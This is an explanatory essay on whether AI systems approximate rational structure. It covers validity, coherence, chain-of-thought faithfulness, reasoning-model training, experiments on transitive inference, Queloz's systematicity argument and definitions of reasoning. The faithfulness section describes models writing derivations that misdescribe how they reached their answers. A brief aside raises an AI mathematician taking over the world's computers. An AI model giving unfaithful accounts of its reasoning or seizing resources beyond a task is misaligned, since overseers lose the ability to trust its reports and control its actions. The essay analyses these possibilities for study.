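# Can AI systems faithfully approximate rational structure?

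## What does it mean for an AI system to approximate rational structure?

Rational structure is the set of relations that hold among beliefs, reasons and conclusions when someone reasons well. Some claims support others, some exclude others, and degrees of belief must be consistent with one another. Philosophers, logicians and psychologists have mostly studied these relations in people, but the same questions now arise about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models often give reasons for their answers. They may reach an answer through something like good reasoning, or through patterns learned from text that happen to produce the same answer.

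A small puzzle illustrates most of the issue: if Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, who is shortest? Cy is, and almost anyone can explain why. Ann must also be taller than Cy, so Cy is shorter than both. Inferring from the premises that Ann is taller than Cy relies on the transitivity of "taller than", which means that whenever x is taller than y and y is taller than z, x is taller than z.

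In an older use of the word, AI researchers usually call an agent "rational" if it maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the actions with the best average result on some score, according to the review *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018). This definition is about actions, whereas rational structure concerns what to believe and what follows from it. A chess program can pick excellent moves without drawing any inference about Ann's height.

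### Three accounts of the structure

The oldest account is logical validity. An inference is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that many logicians also require the inference to hold because of its form, whatever its subject. "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, so Peter is Greg's cousin" meets the first condition but not the second, because it depends on what the family words mean. The height inference also depends on meaning. If "the mother of" replaces "taller than", the conclusion no longer follows, since Ann would be Cy's grandmother. To be valid by form alone, the height inference needs transitivity as a third premise. The puzzle does not state transitivity, so a system that draws the inference probably gets it from the meaning of "taller".

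An argument is either valid or invalid, but people are seldom certain of their premises. Probabilistic coherence extends the demand to credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Under the laws of probability, no credence can be negative, and every logical truth must have a credence of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences. Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.41 in its denial break these laws because they add up to 1.01 instead of 1.

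The laws also govern how doubt travels through an argument. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in each of the two height premises and no doubt at all about transitivity. "Ann is taller than Cy" can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most 0.1 + 0.1. So the credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.8. The general theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces to Patrick Suppes, covers every valid argument. Write U for uncertainty, or 1 minus the credence:

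U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

The guarantee weakens with each added premise. For a line of eleven people and ten premises, each with probability 0.9, the uncertainties sum to 1, so coherence allows the conclusion to have probability 0.

Most everyday reasons don't fit either account well. If Bo bumps his head on a door frame that Cy walks under, that is a reason to think Bo is taller. It isn't proof, since Cy may have stooped, and few people could put a number on it. The philosopher Robert Brandom starts from relations like these in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018). He describes speakers as moving in a "space of reasons", the relations that make some things reasons for or against others. For him, to understand a claim is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it and what is incompatible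 with it. People handle these relations in practice before they have logical words such as "if" and "not", which let them state what they were already doing. On this view, someone who asserts that Ann is taller than Bo but won't accept "Bo is shorter than Ann" has not grasped what "taller" means. Applied to everything a thinker believes, the same concern becomes the ideal that Queloz (2025) describes in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, a body of thought that is "consistent, coherent, comprehensive, and parsimoniously principled".

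The wider account is the most faithful to how people argue. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody has a formula for the whole space of reasons like the ones testers can use to check validity or coherence.

### Fitting together and answering to reasons

A set of beliefs can fit together and still be unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes structural rationality, which is coherence among attitudes, from substantive rationality, which is responsiveness to the reasons there are. Someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs and that she has overcooked the eggs fails structurally because her beliefs contradict one another. Someone who believes in astrology may have coherent beliefs but still fail substantively, because the evidence doesn't support astrology.

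Ann, Bo and Cy can illustrate both failures. Suppose a model affirms that Ann is taller than Bo, that Bo is taller than Cy and that Cy is taller than Ann. We can tell that something is wrong without seeing the premises. Now suppose another model reads the same premises, replies that Cy is tallest and Ann shortest, and gives the same order however the user rephrases the question. Its answers are consistent with each other but ignore the only evidence it was given, so it would pass a test of consistency alone.

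Identifying an incoherence also doesn't settle what to give up. In an example from the philosophical literature, Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he cannot fly. He could restore coherence by concluding that he can fly. His evidence, rather than the requirement of coherence, favours dropping the belief that he is Superman instead.

Philosophers disagree about how deep the distinction between coherence and responsiveness to reasons goes. Some hold that incoherence is only a sign that at least one of the clashing attitudes lacks the support of reasons. The main objection is that evidence sometimes permits more than one credence. For example, it might permit a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in a claim, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in its denial. Credences of 0.61 in the claim and 0.4 in its denial would then each be permissible, but they would be incoherent together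 because they sum to 1.01. One reply is that evidence never permits more than one credence. Whichever side is right, the distinction is useful for testing AI systems, because a coherence test needs only the system's answers, while a test of responsiveness also needs the evidence the system had.

### How a language model produces an answer

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) outlines how a language model works. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Each token begins as a list of numbers in the network. In successive layers, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "Cy" can come to carry information from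 the premises about Cy. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a vast body of text, then train it on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies.

The model may have acquired transitivity even though nothing in that procedure mentions it. Ruling this out on that basis would commit what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", the mistake of treating the objective a system was trained on as a full description of what the system does. They also survey a long dispute over whether language models have beliefs at all. Much testing can go ahead without settling that dispute, since a model's answers can contradict one another whether or not it has beliefs.

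A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. For the height puzzle, it might put the three people in order and then pick the last. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the chain works as a scratchpad and lets the model solve problems that take too many successive steps for a single pass through the network.

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained further to make use of such text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one method in detail. The company trained its first version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and rules scored each attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Training then made attempts that scored above their group's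 average more likely and those below it less likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The responses grew longer, and the model began to check and revise its own work, which nobody had explicitly taught it. For the finished R1, the company added further training stages, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. OpenAI describes its own reasoning models much more briefly in its 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6, stating that reinforcement learning trains them to produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

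R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the content of its reasoning. Valid steps presumably help on hard problems, so training puts some indirect pressure on the model to produce them. It puts less pressure on the model to describe how the network actually arrived at its answer.

### The answer, the computation and the explanation

Suppose a model is given the height puzzle, answers "Cy" and explains that Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy. Conformity of answers concerns whether the answer is right. Conformity of process concerns whether the computation used the transitivity of "taller than". Faithfulness of written reasoning concerns whether the explanation describes that computation.

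A right answer is easy to check but shows little about how a system reached it. Suppose a system is told that Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, then asked who is shortest. The rule "name the last person mentioned" gives the right answer, Cy, but it is a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on familiar cases without following what makes them right. If the premises are reordered so that "Ann is taller than Bo" comes last, the rule gives Bo. A better rule is to name whoever the premises never describe as taller than someone else. This rule works in either order and for lines of any length. It even amounts to a sound argument by elimination, provided that somebody is shortest, but it never compares Ann with Cy. Exposing this gap requires a different question, such as whether Bo is taller than Dee when Ann, Bo, Cy, Dee and Eve are lined up from tallest to shortest and the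 premises compare only neighbours. The rule can't answer that, because Bo and Dee are each taller than one neighbour and shorter than the other.

This happens in real networks. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models. When each problem presented a new ordering and the training questions covered only neighbouring items, the networks learned to find the matching pair in the text and copy its label. They showed no transitive inference on pairs further apart, yet they still beat chance when a pair included an item from either end of the ordering. When a single ordering stayed fixed throughout training, the networks did infer transitively, again without practice on distant pairs. These networks had arranged the items along something like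 a number line. Because numbers are transitively ordered, a network that compares positions on such a line can infer "Ann above Cy" without being trained on that pair.

It seems fair to count comparing positions as using transitivity, because the representation has the rule built in even though no step applies it. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, treat comparing positions as one of two routes to the answer. On the "geometric" route, a system reads the order off stored ranks, which gets easier the further apart two items are. On the "algebraic" route, it links the premises one at a time, which gets harder with distance because there are more steps to get wrong. Of 18 language models, 15 showed both patterns, with accuracy that rose with distance for facts learned in training, such as which of two countries has more people,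 and fell with distance for invented people ordered by height.

That fall alone is weak evidence for step-by-step linking, because a system that merely looks up neighbouring pairs would also do worse on distant ones. In 18 of 19 models, the amount of written reasoning needed for good accuracy also grew with distance, which adds some support. Stronger evidence comes from interfering with the network, the approach behind causal abstraction. When Russin and colleagues disabled 32 attention components that read the premises in one model, Qwen3-32B, its accuracy after reasoning dropped while its recall of familiar orderings barely changed.

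A model's computation can also be sound even when its answer is wrong. The model might link the premises correctly but then answer the wrong question by naming the tallest person.

A model's explanation can be faithful or unfaithful regardless of whether its answer is correct or its process is sound. A model that simply named the last person mentioned might still write a textbook derivation: Ann is taller than Bo, Bo is taller than Cy, so Cy is shortest. The derivation is true and valid, but it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, and no reader could tell from the text. Another model might use the same shortcut and write that it chose Cy because Cy came last, which is a faithful report of a bad method. With the premises reordered, that model would answer Bo and give the same explanation, which would still be faithful even though the answer was wrong. A network that compared ranks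 might write out an argument by elimination that it never ran, in which case its explanation would be false even though its answer and process were sound.

These possibilities have some experimental support. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of a model's written reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether its answer was correct, and others in which models did better after training on invalid or even nonsensical reasoning. However, a chain of thought written before the answer is part of the computation, since the model takes it as input. The answer may depend on every line of it, or the network may have computed "Cy" before producing the first line.

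### Faithful approximation

No person or machine reasons perfectly, so we should ask how closely an AI system approximates rational structure, and in what respects. As a working definition, an approximation is faithful if it preserves the relations of support, exclusion and coherence within a stated error and over a stated range of cases. This definition can apply to a system's answers or to the computation that produces them, and a system may meet it for one but not the other.

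Approximating rational structure is mainly about how a system's answers relate to one another. Two models might compare the heights of Ann, Bo and Cy in pairs, each with 90 percent accuracy on every pair. One occasionally reverses the whole order, so its three answers are either all right or all wrong, but they always describe a possible order. The other makes its mistakes independently, and in 9 percent of cases its answers form a circle, with each person taller than the next and the last taller than the first. Only the first model preserves the structure of an ordering, although both are equally accurate.

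The definition doesn't specify the ideal, the error allowed or the range of cases. If the ideal is validity, the model only has to report what follows from the premises. If the ideal covers reasons more broadly, the model should also take into account that the person who supplied the premises has never met Cy.

How much error is acceptable depends on the ideal and on the use. Mistakes in plain answers can be counted, but credences need a measure of incoherence, so that a credence of 0.79 in "Ann is taller than Cy", when coherence requires at least 0.8, counts as a smaller fault than a credence of 0.2. The length of the reasoning also matters. A system that gets one step in a hundred wrong will solve a one-step puzzle 99 percent of the time, but if its mistakes are independent, it will get every step of a hundred-step argument right only about 37 percent of the time.

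The range of cases considered can by itself determine whether a system counts as approximating rational structure. Naming the last person mentioned to find the shortest person always works if the premises run from tallest to shortest, but only half the time if their order is random. Familiar subject matter can also affect accuracy. Russin and colleagues gave language models premises that either matched a real-world order, such as US states by population, or reversed it, and had them answer without written reasoning. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was higher when the premises matched the facts. The logic was the same in both conditions, so anyone claiming that a model preserves it has to state whether the premises may contradict what the model learned in training.

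## Why hold AI systems to rational standards?

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz makes the fullest recent case that AI systems should have to meet the standards of good reasoning. This isn't obvious, since people often hold inconsistent beliefs and many useful machines have no beliefs at all. Queloz presents his case as the successor to a challenge that two critics of neural networks issued in 1988, and he asks for much more than they did.

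### From single thoughts to bodies of thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that a neural network could at most be the hardware the mind runs on. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. A traveller with a phrase book can learn one sentence without the other, because each entry stands alone, but nobody knows their native language that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by supposing that the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. A mind that works on arrangements, as a computer program works on strings of symbols, can think both thoughts if it can think either. It can also infer "A" from "A and B", whatever A and B are.

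Networks of the time had no obvious way to do this. Suppose a network stores "John loves Mary" as a set of active features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. To store "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", it adds Bill-as-agent, hates, and Sally-as-patient. But "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six features, so the network represents both thoughts identically. A separate feature for every combination would distinguish them, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

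Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, replied with an experiment. They showed 25 people 14 instructions in a made-up language, each paired with a row of coloured circles, then asked them to carry out ten new instructions that recombined the same words. People produced exactly the right row 80.7 percent of the time. A standard transformer with no added symbolic machinery scored 82.4 percent after training on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Memorising what a word meant in one puzzle did not help in the next, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from a few examples and recombine them.

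The network matches people closely partly because its training answers deliberately included human-like mistakes at about the rate people made them. The match also comes from the best of ten training runs. When that network always gave its top-ranked response, it made no errors. On two standard benchmarks, the method brought error rates below 1 percent, though these tests used new words and new combinations of words, not new sentence structures.

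So a network can acquire systematicity through the right training. But Fodor wanted an explanation of why minds must have it, and Queloz points out that symbol systems probably can't guarantee it either. He also doubts that systematicity reveals a hidden language of symbols in the mind. Someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy may simply be using one ability twice, the ability to think of people as happy.

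Queloz concludes that the old challenge has lost most of its force and was always narrow. A system could understand both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", yet assert them one day and deny them the next. Its thoughts would have the right parts but wouldn't fit together. He lists five ways a whole body of thought can be systematic. It can be consistent (free of contradictions), coherent (its claims support one another), comprehensive (it has no important gaps), principled (its particular claims fall under general ones) and parsimonious (it has no more principles than it needs). Ten unrelated truths, for example, are consistent but not coherent. All five come in degrees, and they can conflict, since covering more cases may take more principles.

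The "hard systematicity challenge" is to build networks that strive for this kind of order. Queloz uses "strive" to mean only that a model tends to produce systematic output and to repair lapses when it or someone else notices them, so a model can strive without desires or consciousness.

### Five reasons for wanting order

Queloz finds five reasons in the history of philosophy for making thought systematic and argues that each also applies to AI, though some apply better than others.

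The most basic reason is that some concern for consistency is part of thinking. A stick looks straight in the air and bent when it is half under water. Someone who saw no conflict between the two appearances wouldn't be treating them as appearances of one stick. Likewise, if a language model asserts a claim, then denies it, and shows no tendency to resolve the conflict when a user points it out, it is hard to say that the model believes either thing. Queloz calls this the constitutive function of systematising. For AI, it supports only a conditional conclusion. A model must have some concern for consistency if it is to count as a thinker, but that gives us no reason to want it to be one. The requirement is also easy to meet, since even a muddled person is bothered by some contradictions.

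Order also helps people understand what they read, which Queloz calls its hermeneutic function. He shares Brandom's view that nobody understands a claim without knowing how it bears on other claims. If a network proposes a scientific hypothesis without relating it to any observation or known principle, scientists may not know how to interpret it. This reason applies easily to AI systems because it concerns the reader's understanding. The model only has to lay out the connections accurately, whether or not it understands them.

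People also use order to decide what to accept, since a claim is easier to believe when it fits with everything else they know. Queloz thinks that our problem with trusting AI is at bottom a problem about when to accept its output. Explanations alone won't solve it, because a model could invent a new principle to justify each answer, and we would be right to distrust it. Queloz acknowledges, however, that a theory can be systematic and still false. People can also accept an output without being given reasons if its source has a good record, as they do with a reliable thermometer.

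Systematising also helps us criticise beliefs, because trying to fit them together reveals hidden conflicts. A user might learn from a model that two of her opinions conflict, or she might press the model to state its principles and find that its answers break them. Queloz connects this with fairness. We expect judges and hospital ethics committees to show that their decisions follow from general principles applied consistently to similar cases, and people affected by AI-assisted decisions can reasonably expect the same.

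This seems the strongest of the five reasons, but orderly text is not enough to satisfy it. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and cites a sensible rule about income, when the applicant's postcode determined the result. The explanation could be consistent, principled and economical and still hide the unfairness. An auditor might uncover it by comparing the model's decisions on many applicants, or by examining the computation. Most of Queloz's argument concerns output, so it supports conformity of answers more directly than conformity of process, though it most clearly needs both in the case of fairness.

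The last function is didactic, because well-organised material is easier to teach and remember. Queloz traces the use of "system" for a body of doctrine to sixteenth-century Protestant theologians, who wanted to clear up confusion about what followers of the new faith should believe. Language models suit this purpose well, because a reader can keep asking them how one point bears on another. Queloz also counts the greater persuasiveness of orderly material as a benefit, but it is a benefit only if the material is true, since a mistake is more dangerous when it is well organised.

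Queloz thinks language models have yet to meet the hard challenge, although his evidence comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. Developers mostly train for order indirectly, for example through human raters, who tend to mark down replies that contradict themselves. This improves single replies but does less for consistency across conversations. Queloz compares models to newspapers whose editors don't care whether today's edition contradicts yesterday's.

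### How much order, and for whom

According to Queloz, how systematic an AI system should be depends on the system, which of the five functions it has to serve, and who is using it. A companion chatbot needs enough consistency to come across as someone in particular. Users won't mind if a coding assistant comes across as a mere pattern-matcher, but its code should be consistent. Researchers may want a model to trace a result to a few general laws, while a defendant needs to see that a court's software applied the same principles to her as to everyone else. A simple scheme that leaves things out may serve a student best. In most conversation, a model that derived everything from first principles would be useless, or at least tedious.

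This makes the proposal more sensible, but also harder to apply to general-purpose models. The same chatbot may write a limerick for one user and explain a drug interaction to the next, so its developer can't pick one level of order to suit the product. The model has to be capable of the highest level any of its users will need and detect when they need it.

### Where the truth may not form a system

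People who hope that models will become more systematic often assume that the world is already systematic. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) examines a version of this assumption from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. When asked how models could overcome gaps and errors in their training text, Amodei described a "relatively simple web of truth", in which true things connect with one another and lies don't fit.

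Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher to show how such a web can fill gaps. Suppose we know that a noughts-and-crosses grid contains exactly one x, that the x isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row. The x must then be in the middle row, and since it isn't in that row's right-hand square, we can work out without being told that it isn't in the right-hand column.

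Connections between truths can expose errors too. A detective may at first believe several witnesses who have agreed on a false story, but the story is likely to eventually conflict with something the detective has established independently.

But errors can spread along the same connections. Queloz cites an argument that goes back to the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. Take two unrelated truths, that Ann is taller than Bo and that Paris is west of Prague. Since the first is true, so is the claim "Either Ann is taller than Bo, or Paris isn't west of Prague". Suppose someone becomes convinced that Ann isn't taller than Bo, but keeps the either-or claim. Those two beliefs imply that Paris isn't west of Prague. A careful reasoner would drop the either-or claim instead, because its only support was the belief she just gave up. To do that, she has to keep track of what supports what, not just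 check for contradictions.

A model can also give consistent answers without using the connections between facts to reach them. Queloz thinks current training methods make answers somewhat more consistent, but do little to make models use the wider connections between facts to fill gaps and correct mistakes.

In any case, he doubts that the web extends to ethics and politics. Truths about geography fit together because they describe one planet, so when two beliefs about it conflict, at least one is wrong. Value pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that some conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict. For example, honesty may require telling a friend that her novel is bad, while kindness requires keeping quiet. Pluralists think neither judgement is wrong, and that whoever chooses one course may rightly regret failing to honour the other value.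 If pluralists are right, a developer who filters conflicting value judgements out of a model's training data makes the model's picture of ethics less accurate.

Some developers have tried to represent the conflicts instead. Kaleido, a model from 2024, lists the values that bear on a situation and scores each for relevance. But an older language model, GPT-4, generated its training data, so a high score mainly means that GPT-4 was likely to mention that value. It is weak evidence of how much the value should count for the person who has to decide. Queloz argues that the decision has to remain with her. Everyone should believe that Paris is west of Prague, but whether to go into philosophy or consulting may depend on what matters most to the person choosing. An adviser can lay out the considerations but can't settle for her which matters most.

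The argument depends on pluralism, which many philosophers reject. Utilitarians, for instance, usually measure every value on a single scale. Even if pluralism is true, it threatens some parts of the ideal much more than others. "Honesty favours telling her" and "kindness favours keeping quiet" don't contradict each other, so a model can assert both and remain consistent. But it can't derive from them, or from some master principle, which should take priority. Pluralism therefore undermines principledness, parsimony and the hope of filling gaps by inference. It does little to justify a model that puts honesty first one day and kindness first the next when nothing about the case has changed.

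### Practices instead of goals

*After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient on how to make AI systems share human values, argues that rational people act within practices, such as mathematics and friendship, that have their own standards of doing well. It objects to the view that a rational agent has final goals and picks whatever means serve them best. Its formula for acting within a practice is "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, which, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, tends to lead to more good mathematics. Scientists committed to the practice of science would try to spread it by doing good science, while scientists who cared only about spreading the truth might turn to fraud or bribery when those worked better.

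The essay sketches how an agent committed to kindness could choose between actions. In simplified notation, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = f(kindness of a) + g(expected kindness of the agent's later actions, given a)

Both f and g are bounded, and g has the smaller range. The agent will therefore accept a slightly less kind act now for much more kindness later. But because g's contribution is limited, no amount of later kindness can make up for a sufficiently unkind act now.

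The agent still maximises this quantity. The essay concedes in a note that expected utility theory can describe such agents, although the utility function would look unnatural. So the dispute is more about which structure is natural for people and safe for machines than about whether rational action has a structure. The essay also admits a gap in its safety claim. An AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it writes a proof, but it is less clear where the practice of mathematics ends, and whether it excludes taking over the world's computers to write more proofs.

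The essay objects to less of Queloz's view than its talk of rational people having no goals suggests. It rejects the urge to explain away a rich set of values as means to a few basic ones, so it conflicts with parsimony, and only where values are concerned. The essay is about action and offers little against consistency or support among beliefs. It even defends caring about truth and non-contradiction for their own sake, and it looks for values that strengthen one another, which resembles coherence.

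### Are right answers enough?

A more practical objection is that none of this matters if the answers are right. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, comes close to this view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* He wants models that solve important problems and speed up science, and finds it "more productive to talk about what they can do" than to explain their successes away. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck also defends the process, saying that the model reasons as a human would.

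Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who has often questioned claims about machine reasoning, offers the best comparison in favor of judging AI systems by their results. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, relies on complex statistical associations. Mitchell says nobody knows what they are, but they seem to work. If reasoning models can do for mathematics what AlphaFold did for biology, scientists could use them the same way and simply verify the results.

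Yet Mitchell also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because she thinks trust depends on it, and not only in fields where software can check the result. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. His demand is also partly about results, but over a wider range of cases. A system that follows the procedure for long addition should be able to handle sums unlike any it has seen, while one that has absorbed many examples may do equally well on familiar sums but fail on a longer one.

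Bubeck's position is strongest where someone can check each answer without knowing where it came from. A proof can be valid even if its author guessed it, and laboratories can test a predicted protein structure by experiment. Better reasoning might still save the checkers some time by giving them fewer bad guesses to check. A long record of success can also justify relying on answers that nobody checks, as it does with thermometer readings.

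But a record of correct answers supports the next answer only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. A system that always names the last person mentioned could solve a long run of height puzzles, then fail when the premises come in another order. Someone who knew about the shortcut could predict that failure, but someone who had only the record could not. This is the best argument for Mitchell's and Linzen's side. It matters most when a check would be expensive or come too late, as it might with a medical diagnosis.

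For some decisions, people are entitled to good reasons as well as a good result. A judge who chose a sentence by tossing a coin would wrong the defendant, even if a later review found the sentence correct.

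## What separates reasoning from imitating reasoning?

Requiring a system to reach right answers for the right reasons assumes that reasoning differs from a good imitation of it. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define the difference, and their accounts often lead to different conclusions about the same system. Most of these accounts start from the suspicion that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is reasoning.

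### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply. The machine takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. A one-hour test allows only finitely many typed conversations, and Block supposed that programmers had written out all those in which one side replies sensibly and stored them in the machine. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that opens with all three messages, and so on until the hour is up.

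Block's machine could discuss the height puzzle or the judge's divorce as well as its programmers could. Block nevertheless argued that it had only the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Nobody could build such a machine, because the table would be too big. Even for height puzzles, the number of entries grows very quickly. Ten named people can be ordered by height in 10! ways, and the nine premises that compare neighbours can be listed in 9! ways, which makes about 1.3 trillion puzzles. With twenty people there are about 3 × 10³⁵. Block thought that size didn't matter to his argument, which was about what intelligence is, not what engineers can build.

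Size does matter for judging real systems, because a network that answers correctly over far more cases than it has room to store can't just be looking them up. But it may still be using a shortcut. For example, the rule "name whoever the premises never describe as taller than someone else" fits on one line and finds the shortest person in all 3 × 10³⁵ puzzles.

### Rules that apply without exception

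In *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) use the term "reasoning zombies" for systems that behave like reasoners but lack valid internal reasoning. The name comes from a thought experiment about beings that act as if they were conscious but experience nothing. Lawrence and Maasch regard a perfect reasoning zombie, which would match a true reasoner in every circumstance, as purely theoretical, but they think imperfect ones already exist.

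What a zombie lacks, on their account, is process validity. *What is AI reasoning?* (2026), the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps the same definition. At each step t, a system has beliefs Bₜ, evidence Eₜ and a set of rules Rₜ. It reasons if every new belief comes from applying one of its rules to what it already believed and to the current evidence:

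Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁), for some rule r in Rₜ

A second kind of rule can revise the rules themselves, so the system can learn new ones. In the height puzzle, the evidence is the two premises. Applying transitivity to them yields the belief that Ann is taller than Cy. Another rule says that whoever is shorter than everyone else is shortest, and applying it yields the belief that Cy is shortest.

A step is valid in this sense if and only if it comes from applying a rule in the set. Unlike logical validity, this doesn't require the rules to lead from truths to truths. The system must apply each rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes", even when the rule deals with uncertainty, as Bayes' rule for updating probabilities does. How the system chooses among its rules doesn't affect validity. It could choose at random and still reason validly, though it probably wouldn't reach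 a useful conclusion.

Almost any computation fits this definition, as Lawrence and Maasch acknowledge. A program that replies "4" to every question follows its rule perfectly. So does a text generator that always picks the word that most often followed the previous one in a collection of text. Lawrence and Maasch respond that fitting the definition may mean little by itself, and in their checklist for researchers they ask for a process that is also useful and nontrivial.

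The problem extends beyond trivial programs. Block's machine follows the rule "Find a conversation that opens this way and type the next line" and never misapplies it. Read literally, the definition therefore makes the machine a valid reasoner, though it looked like a perfect zombie. We can classify it as a zombie only by specifying which other rules it is supposed to follow. For example, it never applies transitivity, even when its reply contains a textbook argument from transitivity. The definition therefore works better for asking whether a system reasons by specified rules than for asking whether it reasons at all. This fits the paper's main demand that researchers define what they mean by reasoning before they measure it.

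One could instead restrict reasoning to minds. The beads of an abacus may represent numbers, and moving them may carry out a sum, but *What's So Special About Reasoning?* (2023) denies that this is inference, because beads aren't mental states. This restriction excludes the abacus and the program that outputs "4", but it also means nobody can say whether language models reason until philosophers agree on whether the models have mental states.

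Requiring exactness raises a different difficulty, because hardly anyone would count as reasoning. A person who adds correctly 99 times in 100 seems to know how to add and sometimes slip, but under this requirement one slip would mean that she wasn't applying the rule the other 99 times. Whether a network is exact also depends on which rules are being checked. It carries out the arithmetic that its weights prescribe on every pass, yet it may apply transitivity correctly only 99 percent of the time. Lawrence and Maasch would call anything short of exactness an emulation of reasoning, possibly a useful one. The size of the shortfall seems more informative than the label for judging how closely a system approximates reasoning.

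It is also not obvious that good reasoners apply logical rules without exception. Modus ponens is the principle that "if A then B" and "A" together imply "B". Harman (1984) points out that the principle has no exceptions, but the corresponding advice, to believe B whenever you believe both premises, has many. Sometimes a person should give up a premise instead, as Ali should give up the belief that he is Superman. And nobody should fill their head with trivial consequences such as 10,001 + 1 = 10,002. Lawrence and Maasch's definition allows rules for withdrawing beliefs, so it can accommodate Ali's change of mind. But it doesn't cover knowing when to use those rules, which is most of what makes someone good at reasoning.

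Experiments could change this view substantially. Lawrence and Maasch take no position on whether reasoning models reason. Once someone has specified the rules, a formal test of implementation can show whether a network's internal steps correspond to them. A single failure shows that the network doesn't apply the rules exactly, but passing any finite number of tests doesn't guarantee that it will pass the next one.

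### Search that adapts to the problem

The choice of steps is central to another definition. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects a question to its answer. They take the idea partly from John Locke, who thought that people reason when they can't compare two ideas directly and have to find others to link them. In their formal version, a system turns the input x into a series of states,

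s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

and stops at the first state that passes a test H(x, sₖ) = 1. The system picks each function f in light of the state it has just reached, so both the route and its length depend on the problem.

Suppose eleven people stand in a line, each premise compares the heights of two neighbours, and the question is whether the first person is taller than the last. A searcher can start with the premise about the first person, move to the neighbour it mentions, and repeat until it reaches the last person. This takes ten steps, compared with two for a line of three people.

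Nwadike and colleagues contrast reasoning with two easier ways of getting the right answer. Memorization reproduces something the system has seen almost word for word, such as the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Comprehension, as they use the term, relies on learned associations. If a question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are and one of the options is "populated areas", the system can choose it just by associating "people" with "populated".

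By this definition, the program that outputs "4" doesn't reason. More surprisingly, a network that has arranged people along an internal number line and compares two positions in a single step doesn't reason either. Some of the networks that Geerts and colleagues trained work this way. Lawrence and Maasch could count the same comparison as reasoning if it were exact. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly support either view. Someone who sees which of two people is taller hasn't reasoned it out, but someone who infers the order from written premises has, even if she does it by picturing the people in a row.

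The formula is also too broad. Nwadike and colleagues list web searches and file lookups as examples of it. Block's machine could follow an index of its stored conversations from entry to entry until it found a match, so its route and stopping point would depend on the input. The verbal definition seems to exclude this, since index entries aren't concepts that connect a question to an answer, but the formula has no criteria for when a state is a concept or a step is a connection.

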